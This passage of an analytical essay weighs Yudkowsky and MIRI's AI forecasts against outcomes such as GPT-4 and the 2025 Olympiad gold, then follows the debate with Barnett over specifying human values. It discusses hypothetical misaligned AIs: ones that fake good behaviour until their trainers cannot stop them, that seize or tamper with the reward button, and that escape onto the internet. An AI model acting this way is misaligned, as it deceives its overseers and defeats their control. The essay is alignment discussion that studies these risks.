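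Bensinger didn't think a long list of such forecasts would show much. In a 2022 argument with another critic, who had accused Yudkowsky of avoiding predictions that anyone could score, he guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI tests would supply 1% to 10% of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about AI. He and Yudkowsky didn't claim to know how to predict such results. But he said it would "genuinely update us a bunch" if somebody else predicted them amazingly well, in advance, for years. This is one of the few times someone on MIRI's side has said what would count against its view. Branwen's 2020 essay partly meets that standard, though he predicted a general trend and not a series of dated results.

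### Hearing a concession about takeoff

Some people heard a larger concession in the Fridman interview. One LessWrong commenter transcribed the exchange about the missing jump and called it a clear sign that Yudkowsky thought recent AI looked more like slow takeoff than fast takeoff, "at least relative to his expectations". The commenter also thought that general intelligence was a neat idea that worked much less well for real systems.

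The commenter is right with that qualification, since a system on the threshold of general intelligence is the kind of intermediate step that slow-takeoff believers had predicted. A fast takeoff, however, would begin only once AI had crossed that threshold. He conceded that progress toward it had been more gradual than he expected, but still thought the rest could be sudden.

Listeners to the same interview also disagreed about whether events could prove him wrong. One admired him for taking a position that would make him look very bad if he was wrong and bring him no praise if he was right, since nobody would be left to give it. Another doubted that anyone could show the position was wrong in his lifetime.

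### Later critics

That doubt became a main criticism. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered people who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They complained that these critics had no standard argument to respond to and, as the title suggests, thought that such stories can't be tested. One reader objected that they accepted only empirical evidence, a move Yudkowsky had criticised many years earlier. Garfinkel's complaint is older, but people were still linking to his post in January 2026.

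The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because GPT-4 can't have counted against MIRI's theory if the theory predicts nothing before the end. A critic could respond that Yudkowsky's views about how AI would develop have failed a test, but that his views about superintelligence haven't been tested.

Yudkowsky's defenders also face a problem if they say his model made no predictions about language models, because he claimed GPT-3 as a substantial victory for that model over Hanson's. If the app that GPT-3 wrote in 2020 was evidence for his model, then the continued gains from adding layers, up to GPT-4, can be evidence against it.

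## Did the earlier view rule out what happened?

Yudkowsky's admission counts against his theory only to the extent that the theory made GPT-4 unlikely. Someone who thinks almost anything could happen can be surprised by the outcome without having been wrong. So it matters how far he had committed himself, first in the debate with Hanson and then in 2021, when Christiano spent hours trying to get predictions from him.

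### Scoring the debate with Hanson

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to judge in detail who did better. To avoid picking out either man's best or worst moments, the reviewer used only the 700-page debate book and compared the two men with each other. Most of the argument can't be scored yet because it concerns what a self-improving AI would do, but both men also made smaller predictions about AI before it could improve itself. The reviewer kept the predictions on which some fifteen years had brought strong evidence, mostly claims that appear several times in the book. For each, the reviewer asked whether those years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson.

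| Claim, worded as Yudkowsky's side | Verdict | Qualification or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built store of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, clearly | One commenter thought Hanson's liking for Cyc should cost him on other items too |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | Both men had given very wide ranges of dates |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly | Companies still train most language models from scratch |
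| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson, clearly | Yudkowsky may have meant improvements inside a trained mind |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson, clearly | Researchers' time may have been the tighter limit |
| Human knowledge matters little next to the right architecture | Neither | One commenter would have given this to Hanson |
| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Neither | Yudkowsky probably never made this claim in the debate |

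The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, and that readers who weigh the items differently could defend anything from a draw to a large win for him.

The points Hanson won about sharing matter a lot for foom, because a lone project can only race ahead if others can't easily copy it. Yudkowsky had thought that even two AIs with the same architecture would form their concepts separately and, in effect, think in different languages. But by 2023 nearly everyone used transformers, and an improvement to the transformer helped with speech, pictures and text at once. People could even average the parameters of two versions of an image generator that had received different extra training, and get a network that sensibly combined them.

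One commenter was very surprised by this verdict and would have reversed it, because companies throw away most of what an old language model has learned when they train a new one. Averaging networks also works only if they share the early part of their training. Others replied that other methods exist, such as training one model on another's answers, which hobbyists were already doing with GPT-4. Both sides have a point, since trained networks can't exchange knowledge as easily as people copy files, but methods spread quickly between companies, and Yudkowsky's scenario of a lone project depended on them spreading slowly.

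The item about computing power is closest to the later surprise over GPT-4. The reviewer dates the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its components were mostly old, but its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network in about a week. According to figures the reviewer gave in the comments, the computing power used in a training run then grew more than 10,000-fold by 2020, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 44. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 70% of the combined gain. One commenter thought that even this overstated the contribution of algorithms, because the 44 comes from one specific measure.

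Another commenter argued that researchers' time had been the real limit. People in 2008 might have taken many years to work out what to do with today's chips, but they would have made quick progress on their own machines if somebody had sent them the 2017 transformer paper. That may be true, but it helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because he had guessed that the right program would run on a desktop computer, and nobody has built a human-level mind that runs on one.

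The reviewer also looked at where the predictions came from. Hanson relied on ideas from economics that had already passed tests elsewhere. Yudkowsky inferred, partly from human evolution, that computing power would play a small role, and the predictions he based on that inference mostly failed. This matters for his wider theory because he also compares humans with chimpanzees to argue that AI will cross a sudden threshold.

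Even so, none of the seven claims was that a huge language model would fail. Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have bet on clever, inexpensive methods over expensive scale and been surprised by GPT-3, but could not have pointed to a sentence that ruled it out. After searching the whole book for clear predictions, the reviewer advised readers to ignore anyone who claims a great track record without naming the predictions.

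### Christiano asks for predictions

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky had already argued about track records in September 2021, in an online chat that MIRI later published. Cotra had written Open Philanthropy's forecast of human-level AI. Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as a defeat for people who extrapolate trends. He repeated this complaint that autumn over the word "flatfooted". He told Yudkowsky that he waffled on nearly every prediction about the years before the end. He offered to bet on benchmark scores, the economic value of coding models, wages, robotics or the price of computing power, and said Yudkowsky could choose the topic.

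Yudkowsky answered, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." If a trend had held for a couple of years, he would usually guess that it would continue, like any competent forecaster. He expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which, and in 2015 he couldn't have named Go as one of them. Cotra suggested betting on a basket of tests, since Yudkowsky should expect more breaks than Christiano did even if he couldn't name them. Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano would turn out to be using the same default forecast.

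Christiano's reply is hard to answer. He said that if the two methods agree about everything before the end, their track records can't differ. Yudkowsky could still be right about the end, but then he had no grounds for saying that reality kept surprising people like Christiano.

Yudkowsky did offer a few signs to look for. He predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it. He also said that once spending on a single project to build general AI passed $50 billion, an observer should weakly begin to think that the world looked more like Christiano's picture. At $10 trillion, the evidence for that picture would be perhaps twenty to one. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Announcing a plan isn't the same as spending the money, and data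 centres also serve paying customers, but by this test, which Yudkowsky set beforehand, events have moved towards Christiano's picture.

When MIRI published the chat in November, the argument continued in the comments. This time Yudkowsky asked Christiano to say which abilities, rather than which test scores, stacked layers would and would not produce in the next five years. Branwen had just mocked people who can extend the curve of a model's prediction error but can't say which ability will appear next, or at what point on the curve a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet. Yudkowsky thought those were the questions that mattered.

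Christiano said he would answer any specific question, but disliked being the only one making predictions. He then gave the forecast described earlier, of crude reasoning and research ability, for a system built from stacked layers, known training methods and simple ways of letting a model compute for longer, with "nothing clever" added. He expected steady gains in proving theorems, learning new skills, and proposing and running machine-learning experiments, but none of these at human level within five years. He also gave a 10% chance that such a system would by then be clearly on course to improve itself, though slowly.

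The five years end in November 2026. Christiano was right about the direction but too cautious about theorems, since language models reached the standard of the world's best school-age mathematicians in 2025. AI companies also have models write and run machine-learning experiments, which is at least the crude version he described. He had long predicted that companies would train models to imitate human behaviour, and he also expected them to follow this with a much smaller amount of feedback on longer tasks. This describes fairly well how companies came to train reasoning models, although they now put far more effort into the feedback stage than they did in 2021.

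Yudkowsky's own answer was a guess about translation between Chinese and English. He seems to have been right, since models smaller than GPT-3 now translate fluently between the two. But he gave no date, and Christiano said at the time that such a result wouldn't surprise him, so the result doesn't help us choose between their views.

Yudkowsky also said in this exchange that people can rarely tell more than about two years ahead that AI will not be able to do something. He recalled asking a gathering of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that definitely couldn't be done in two years. After a silence, one of them named Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI reached the stated level the year after the two years ran out. He was criticizing people who confidently say that AI won't do something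 for ten years, but the same rule applies to anyone who said that stacking layers would never reach general intelligence, and it makes his own older opinion of stacked layers look rash.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The exchange included one pair of probabilities, the forecasts mentioned earlier for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece, for a total of 42.

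Christiano began by saying an AI gold was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if a run of shocking results in 2023 led to a gold in 2024. Someone pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave about 8% for 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled it to "at least 16%". Christiano first said less than 4%, then went through ten years of old problems, found that gold had often required fewer correct solutions than he remembered, and raised his figure to 8%.

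Christiano restated the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance, and Christiano less than 8%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number for this. The hardest problem would normally mean problem 6, but it would mean problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

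In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that a model had solved problems 1 to 5 of the International Math Olympiad and failed problem 6. Both models earned the same score, 35 points (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), which was enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had originally said the ability would exist by the end of 2025, and Christiano later said on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The July results seem to satisfy both versions. They would not have satisfied a version that required a publicly accessible model, because neither company had released its model. Another market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved to "no".

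Christiano's second forecast held up, though its exact terms mattered. In 2024, Google's systems solved problem 6 but failed problem 3. Under those terms, problem 3 counted instead of problem 6, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

One standard way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base 2, the unit is a bit. Treating the two limits as exact forecasts, the scores for the gold are

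Yudkowsky: log₂ 0.16 ≈ −2.64

Christiano: log₂ 0.08 ≈ −3.64.

Scores nearer zero are better, so Yudkowsky wins by one bit, or a factor of two. Christiano had promised him that much credit if it happened. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, the margin would have been two bits.

But both men thought that a gold was unlikely. Without one, Yudkowsky would have scored −0.25 and Christiano −0.12, a lead of 0.13 bits for Christiano. About eight such questions on which nothing happened would therefore cancel Yudkowsky's win. Even if 16% was exactly the right probability, his average gain per question would be only

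0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits.

He would need about twenty similar questions before he could expect to be one bit ahead. They had settled on one.

The result also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models could have missed gold. Christiano had noticed in 2021 how much the medal depends on the year's problems, so he added the forecast about the hardest one.

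Many people closer to the work were also surprised. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he thought gold was "really unlikely in 2025". In 2021 he had predicted that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a set of much easier competition problems, according to his announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for giving a higher number than most.

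The method that won gold is less favourable to Yudkowsky. He had guessed that theorem-proving needed a key trick, as Go had needed a way to combine neural networks with search. The 2024 systems, which won silver, looked a bit like that. They were custom-built, people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and Willison noted that some solutions took up to three days. For the gold, however, OpenAI used a language model that read the ordinary problem statements and wrote ordinary proofs. In a statement quoted on Redwood Research's blog, the company stressed that this was not "a specific formal math system". So although the timing was closer to Yudkowsky's forecast, the method was closer to what Christiano had described, unless the training itself contained the trick.

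### Do reasoning models count as stacked layers?

At its narrowest, Yudkowsky's doubt in the September 2021 chat was whether scaling GPT-3 in the most direct way would supply the "deep core" it lacked. A commenter who mostly shared his views had heard that the next GPT wouldn't be much bigger than GPT-3, and predicted that it would still be more impressive than people like Christiano would expect. The prediction was a reasonable test, but it couldn't be checked because OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fridman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One reader of the 2023 review thought the main difference was much more computing power.

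OpenAI came closer to a public test in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which it presented mainly as a product of scaling up text prediction. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4 at many things, but o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model with special training in reasoning, easily beat it at competition mathematics. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's narrow claim, but it isn't decisive, because an even larger model might have caught up if anyone had been willing to spend the money.

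Companies still begin training a reasoning model by having a transformer predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In the announcement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI credited its Olympiad result to advances in this kind of training and in letting the model think for longer, and Wei said the approach was not a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

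None of this has to add a layer to the network, though in one sense long reasoning adds layers while the model is running. A network with 96 layers performs 96 steps in sequence to produce one piece of text. If it produces 10,000 pieces, using the earlier ones as input for each new one, it performs 960,000 steps in sequence. Christiano allowed for something like this in 2021 when he included simple ways of using more computing power when answering. If reasoning models count as one of these ways, they support his view.

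Yudkowsky could reply that the training was the missing idea. In the September chat he offered to say whether a proposed change was large or small, and Christiano and colleagues went through five. He was tempted to call a "mixture of experts", in which only part of a network works on each word, a small change. He thought replacing the transformer's attention with a lookup over a longer text would be borderline, but a big change if the model could then handle a hundred times as much text. He called layers that solve optimisation problems internally a big change. He considered reusing the network's earlier internal results and sharing parameters between layers a small step beyond an existing design, which had itself been a large step. The last proposal, to have the network take random internal actions and train them by reinforcement learning, sounded large to him, though he wasn't sure he was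 picturing it correctly.

That proposal resembles the way companies train reasoning models, except that the random steps are now pieces of text that people can read. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 pieces of text at once, and some later models can handle a million, well over a hundred times as many, though without replacing attention with a lookup. So he has a reasonable case, by the ratings he made before anyone knew the outcome, that today's models are more than stacked layers.

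But he would have had that case almost whatever happened. Christiano pointed out that, on these definitions, the field was already producing more than one big change a year. Suppose that big changes arrive at random, at an average of one a year. The chance of getting none in five years is

e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%.

Anyone who predicts that the best model in five years will contain at least one big change is then 99% likely to be right, and learns almost nothing from being right. Yudkowsky acknowledged this problem, saying that companies would adopt any innovation, including ones that made no deep difference, and that this made his view "hard to bet on".

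Christiano suggested asking how much more computing power the old design would have needed to match the new methods. If ten or a hundred times more would have been enough, the new methods kept progress on the existing trend, as he expected. If the old design couldn't have matched them at any realistic size, Yudkowsky was right that something was missing. This is a much better test, but somebody would have to train a plain descendant of GPT-3 at enormous cost to run it. Christiano had noticed the same difficulty with the networks that people used before transformers, since few people work on tuning an old design once a better one exists.

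In that chat, Yudkowsky named one observation that would favour his theory. He said that if GPT-like systems levelled off and needed any new architectural idea to get much further, this would suggest that humans differ from chimpanzees in more than brain size. By the same logic, continued progress without a new idea must be at least slight evidence against his theory. If OpenAI built GPT-4 the way he guessed in March 2023, GPT-4 was such evidence. The later turn to reasoning training may have restored some support for his theory, depending on whether a new way of training counts as a new architecture. He had said "architectural", and most of these models are still transformers.

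## Did MIRI miss how well models would understand human values?

Yudkowsky readily admitted that he had misjudged how far stacking more layers would go. He made no similar admission about how well models would understand human values, though some critics thought he should. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, made their case most carefully in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an October 2023 LessWrong post. He argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had once thought it would be hard to give a computer a usable account of what people want, and that GPT-4 had come close to supplying one. He concluded that all three should probably consider alignment easier than they used to.

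### What Barnett claimed

Some people were already making a cruder charge, that MIRI had said AIs wouldn't understand what people want and GPT-4 plainly does. Barnett rejected this charge, and later put a warning at the top of his post for readers who thought he was making it. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand people, and had always said it might not care.

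Barnett was writing about what MIRI called value specification or value identification. An entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, defined this as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". Barnett took a solution to be a function that engineers can use and that rates how good an outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would.

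He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to this. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions in a form people could read. He expected that engineers would soon be able to ask a model that also handled images whether an outcome was good, and use its reply as the function. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that models would soon do this about as reliably as people.

Barnett also guessed that MIRI's people made this mistake because they expected AI to master language only just before it reached general intelligence, too late for that mastery to help with alignment.

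### Knowing, describing and acting

Suppose an AI helps look after Rosa, an old woman who keeps forgetting her heart tablets. Someone suggests crushing them into her soup without telling her.

The AI may know what people want. It can predict that Rosa would be furious and that her doctor and daughter would object too. But it might keep this to itself or lie about it.

The AI's makers may also have a usable *description* of what people want. When they ask whether the plan is acceptable, the AI reliably answers that it isn't, because Rosa is entitled to decide what she swallows. If it can judge any plan this reliably, engineers can turn its answers into scores and use them to train another machine.

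Or the AI may *act* on what people want. For example, if it runs Rosa's kitchen and has to make sure she takes her tablets, it doesn't hide them in the soup, even when nobody would find out and its results would look better.

GPT-4 clearly has a lot of knowledge about human values. Barnett mainly claimed that it also provides a description of them, at least for plans that somebody can put into words. He added that it usually does what its users mean rather than taking their words too literally, which is a modest way of acting on those values. But he didn't claim that it cares about them, and he agreed that getting a powerful AI to care looked like the hard part.

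A description that works well for Rosa's family could still fail when a powerful machine uses it. Suppose it gives the wrong score to one plan in a thousand. Someone who tries ten plans will probably never notice. A machine that searches a million plans will come across about a thousand with wrong scores, and if it picks the plan with the highest score, it will tend to pick one that the description wrongly rates as excellent. Barnett accepted in the comments that something like this could happen, but he hoped that millions of AIs with roughly human abilities and decent values would help people deal with it.

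### The older texts in context

Critics most often cite a parable, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, he imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs. In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and tell it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

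The device in the parable takes no English, so the parable can't show that an AI would misunderstand English. But the user does fail because they lack a description, so Barnett is right that the parable presents describing our values as hard. However, it is about someone who writes the description by hand, and it offers little evidence about whether a machine could learn one.

MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a 2017 version, warns that an AI could be clever enough to work out what its makers intended and still not pursue it, so its makers have to build that in as well. People, for example, know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway. The agenda therefore distinguished knowing what was intended from acting on it six years before the argument about GPT-4. It also says that writing out everything the operators intend is "implausible if not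 impossible, even for simple tasks", and compares this to recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write a rule for that, but a system can learn it from examples, and MIRI thought an AI might learn values in the same way.

That is roughly how GPT-4 got its description. So the agenda treated learning as a research problem without calling it hopeless, and nobody at MIRI seems to have expected so much learning to come as a by-product of predicting text.

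Barnett also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In context, this claim is narrower than it sounds. Soares was worried about finding the part of an AI's world model that represents a person's preferences, and keeping track of it as the model changes. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is diamonds models the world as made of atoms. When it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything in its model that counts as carbon. Asking GPT-4 a question in English doesn't solve that problem, though it may avoid it, if the answers are honest.

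In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. He also said most of the critical work was in designing a good way to learn values and making sure the AI was properly connected to the result. This is good evidence for Barnett's view, because Soares treated getting a description of human values as a large part of the job, alongside getting the AI to act on it.

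The Arbital entries suggest the same thing. One says that even if an AI can have any goal, building a nice one might still be easy if niceness didn't take so much work to specify. Another, which Barnett assumed Yudkowsky wrote, says that a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value would probably solve "the whole problem". But that function would have to start from the physics, whereas GPT-4 judges a few paragraphs of text in which somebody has already picked out the people and what is happening to them.

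Bensinger had argued in 2013 that an AI could know what people want without acting on it, in an essay whose title, "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care," became a slogan. He was answering people who thought that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to hurt anyone, and that a clever one would obey. He replied that programmers have to give the AI its goals at the start, when it's still too simple to understand them. By the time it does understand, it has no reason to swap its goals for the programmers' goals. Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the goal in its code, and ignores only what the programmers meant by it.

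Some of the essay looks wrong in hindsight. Bensinger thought getting an AI to fully understand an instruction to be friendly looked at least as hard as programming the friendliness in directly. He also thought it would be hard to reward a machine for giving better and better answers to ethical dilemmas. OpenAI did something quite like that with GPT-4, although it rewarded the answers people preferred, which aren't always the right ones.

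Readers at the time did understand that the concern was whether an AI would care what humans wanted. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion from before GPT-3, one reader summarised Yudkowsky's view that an AI whose only goal is to make humans happy would put everyone on a dopamine drip. It would understand that its programmers hadn't wanted this, but it wouldn't care.

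Together, the texts clear MIRI of the crude charge. They also support Barnett's claim that MIRI thought it would be hard to describe human values, as well as to make an AI act on them. They give less support to his claim that GPT-4 can nearly describe them, because several call for a description that would still hold if the AI's picture of the world changed, or if it were searched very thoroughly for loopholes. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. It would be if the description were only used to advise people, but MIRI wanted one that a superintelligence could safely maximise.

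### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because an AI's preferences would have to include something complicated, and nobody knows how to put anything into them reliably. He argued that better prediction doesn't solve this problem, just as smoother ball bearings wouldn't make a perpetual motion machine possible.

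He granted that GPT-4 had surprised MIRI, and said this was why MIRI hadn't worded its old explanations to prevent this misreading. He wished somebody had archived his past conversations so that he could show how often he had distinguished predicting from preferring.

Barnett complained that this answered someone else's argument, since he had never said MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He seems to be right, because Yudkowsky distinguished what an AI predicts from what it prefers, while Barnett's claim was about a description of human values that engineers can extract and use. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was grouping this description with the AI's knowledge and saying that neither was the really hard part.

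Another critic told Yudkowsky that he had clearly expected AIs not to grasp human concepts until they were nearly superintelligent, or already past that point. The best evidence is from 2010, when Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The writer then compared this to chess, where computers took a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters, so the remark was about how soon one ability would follow the other, not alignment. Yudkowsky's praise suggests that he expected the two abilities to arrive fairly close together, as Barnett had guessed, but a gap of "a few decades" is loose enough that GPT-4 hasn't refuted it.

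A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's called the central role of language models a "small update in favor of alignment success", because people might find a way to make readable English sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. He still wouldn't want to put a model's predictions of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world or letting people correct it. He thought the training text lacked such goals because people don't have them, though someone pointed out that people do write about them.

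### Soares's reply

Soares thought Barnett had misunderstood him. He quoted the abstract of his own paper, which says that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without necessarily acting on them. He found it hard to see why GPT-4's ethical answers should matter. His best guess was that they suggested human values are easier to extract from human data than he used to think, and Barnett accepted this.

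Even so, Soares said, this concerned less than a fifth of the problem. He thought the hard part of specifying values was singling out things that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering many dilemmas as well as a person does wasn't enough to do this. Barnett asked whether ordinary people could single them out. Soares said they couldn't do it directly, or in a form suitable for a superintelligence, but careful people could do it indirectly by telling the AI to work out what humanity would want if it had thought for much longer. He said an AI that relied on GPT-4's model of humanity instead would probably reach a much worse result, because small errors in how GPT-4 models people's reflection would grow.

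Barnett wanted a prediction. Soares said that an upcoming model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what a superintelligence should do, wouldn't come up with such an indirect scheme by itself. This prediction could turn out to be false, but Soares admitted that it is more a test of original thought and has little to do with whether a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones.

More helpfully, he conceded in passing that when he explained to newcomers why alignment was hard, he had usually begun with how complicated and fragile human values are, because that was the easiest step to follow. His own best guess was that the indirect approach would deal with most of that difficulty. If so, even an attentive listener could easily have overestimated how hard he thought the description was. In the exchange with Barnett, he doesn't seem to have said whether AI had learned language sooner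 than he expected.

### Bensinger's reply

In a statement that Barnett quotes, Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people at science, "so this is an update to some of our models of AI". Yudkowsky wasn't the only person at MIRI who publicly admitted surprise at GPT-4. Bensinger was also more precise than Yudkowsky had been in his podcast interviews that March, since he named an ability and the order in which he had expected things to happen.

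He denied that this made alignment look easier. He argued that it would do so only if MIRI had once believed that alignment was hard because computers were bad at language, and in that case somebody there would surely have written it down. He went through Barnett's quotations one by one. In a 2016 talk, for instance, Yudkowsky had told a story about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. That AI knows exactly what they want, since it talks with them in good English, works out that they would stop it from tampering with their brains, and behaves well until they can't stop it.

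Bensinger wrote his 2013 essay before he worked at MIRI, and he now thought some of its points were false or confusing, including its assumption that programmers could write an AI's goals by hand. He also said that in 2014 MIRI had somewhat reluctantly settled on the term "value specification" for whatever would be left to do once people could reliably make an AI maximise diamonds. MIRI had thought of this remaining work as a fairly small part of the problem, though not a trivial one.

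After Barnett explained that he meant a description engineers could use, Bensinger said he now saw why that differed from an AI being good with language. But he added, "I don't think MIRI ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem." That seems too strong, because Soares included learning values in the critical work in his 2017 talk. Barnett replied to Bensinger by citing the Arbital passage about solving the whole problem.

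### What a description is good for

Bensinger also asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about values when they could already consult a person. Barnett answered that engineers can put a model inside a computer program, where it could grade everything another AI does during training, far more often and more cheaply than people could. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working, as long as somebody also solved "inner alignment", which means getting the trained AI to adopt the goal its training rewards. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, pressed him on what that would involve. Kokotajlo said that if it means the AI keeps the intended goal in situations very unlike its training, it sounds like basically the whole alignment problem.

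Some readers restated the dispute in terms of information. If it takes *N* bits to specify what people want, an AI with randomly chosen goals would have about a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of wanting the same things. The parable about wishes suggests that *N* is huge. But the program "ask GPT what's good" is very short, and Barnett agreed that this was a fair summary of his point. Someone on MIRI's side replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others called this a poor comparison, because a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model could share the AI's knowledge and check every decision.

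Another commenter argued that the length of the message matters less than how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose that an AI with a detailed picture of the world needs 40 bits to point to "what people want" and 35 bits to point to "what people will approve of". If training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit halves the odds, the AI is

2⁴⁰⁻³⁵ = 32

times as likely to end up wanting approval. A better model of the world might cut the two figures to 20 and 15. Both goals are then much easier to point to, and the odds are still 32 to 1 against the one we want. The figures are invented, but they show how a model could get far better at understanding values without becoming any more likely to adopt them.

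Training also corrects an AI's knowledge more reliably than its goals. An AI with false beliefs about people will make bad predictions, and training will correct those beliefs. But an AI that secretly wants to calculate digits of pi, and realises that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get the chance, will behave just like one that shares their values. One sceptic answered that trainers decide what to reward, and can punish bad conduct as readily as false statements. That's true of conduct they can see, and it may be enough for systems like GPT-4. The two sides disagree about whether it would be enough for an AI that understood its training and had reasons to hide something, and the old texts can't settle that.

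### The argument resumes in 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his parable. He said people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to be bad at predicting human values. He also said its example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". Barnett, unsure whether the note was aimed at him, replied that October and repeated that he had never read MIRI that way. He argued that with a reliable function for rating outcomes, an AI would only have to care about that function, which is much simpler to point to than the whole of human value.

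This time Yudkowsky addressed the description itself. He allowed that a perfect one might simplify some approaches to alignment, but said these would still be too hard because nobody can get an AI to pursue any chosen goal. He added that engineers can't simply attach a function to an AI, since the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it takes the form of a person pressing a button, the AI may find that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett was more hopeful that people could keep control of the supervision. He said that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, and that people could use AI tools with no goals of their own to help. Yudkowsky objected that Barnett was judging a text from 2007 by ideas that other people had developed years later.

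He has a point about the dates, and the note is correct about the crude charge. It's less convincing about the parable's purpose, since the parable begins by sorting genies into safe and unsafe kinds and goes on to discuss what more intelligent genies might do. One LessWrong reviewer called it implausible to deny that this was a parable about AI. The reviewer thought nearly everyone in the community, not just MIRI, had changed their minds since 2007 about whether people could safely get a rough version of human values into a convenient form, and that many had forgotten doing so.

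A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated it without relying on what MIRI in particular had said. He wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly imagined an AI that would follow its stated goal literally, with disastrous results, and that language models mostly don't behave like that.

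## Should the surprise make one more or less worried?

Yudkowsky told Patel that the success of stacked layers "makes everything a lot more grim." He could have taken the success of language models as good news, because they learn from human writing, answer in English, and by 2023 had spent some time near human ability without doing great harm.

### Why he thought simpler was worse

Suppose a bank's computer refuses a loan. If somebody wrote the program by hand, a programmer can usually find the line responsible, perhaps a rule about income. If the bank trained a network on old loan decisions, people wrote only the short program that did the training. The decision then depends on millions of numbers that nobody chose, and reading them explains very little about why the loan was refused.

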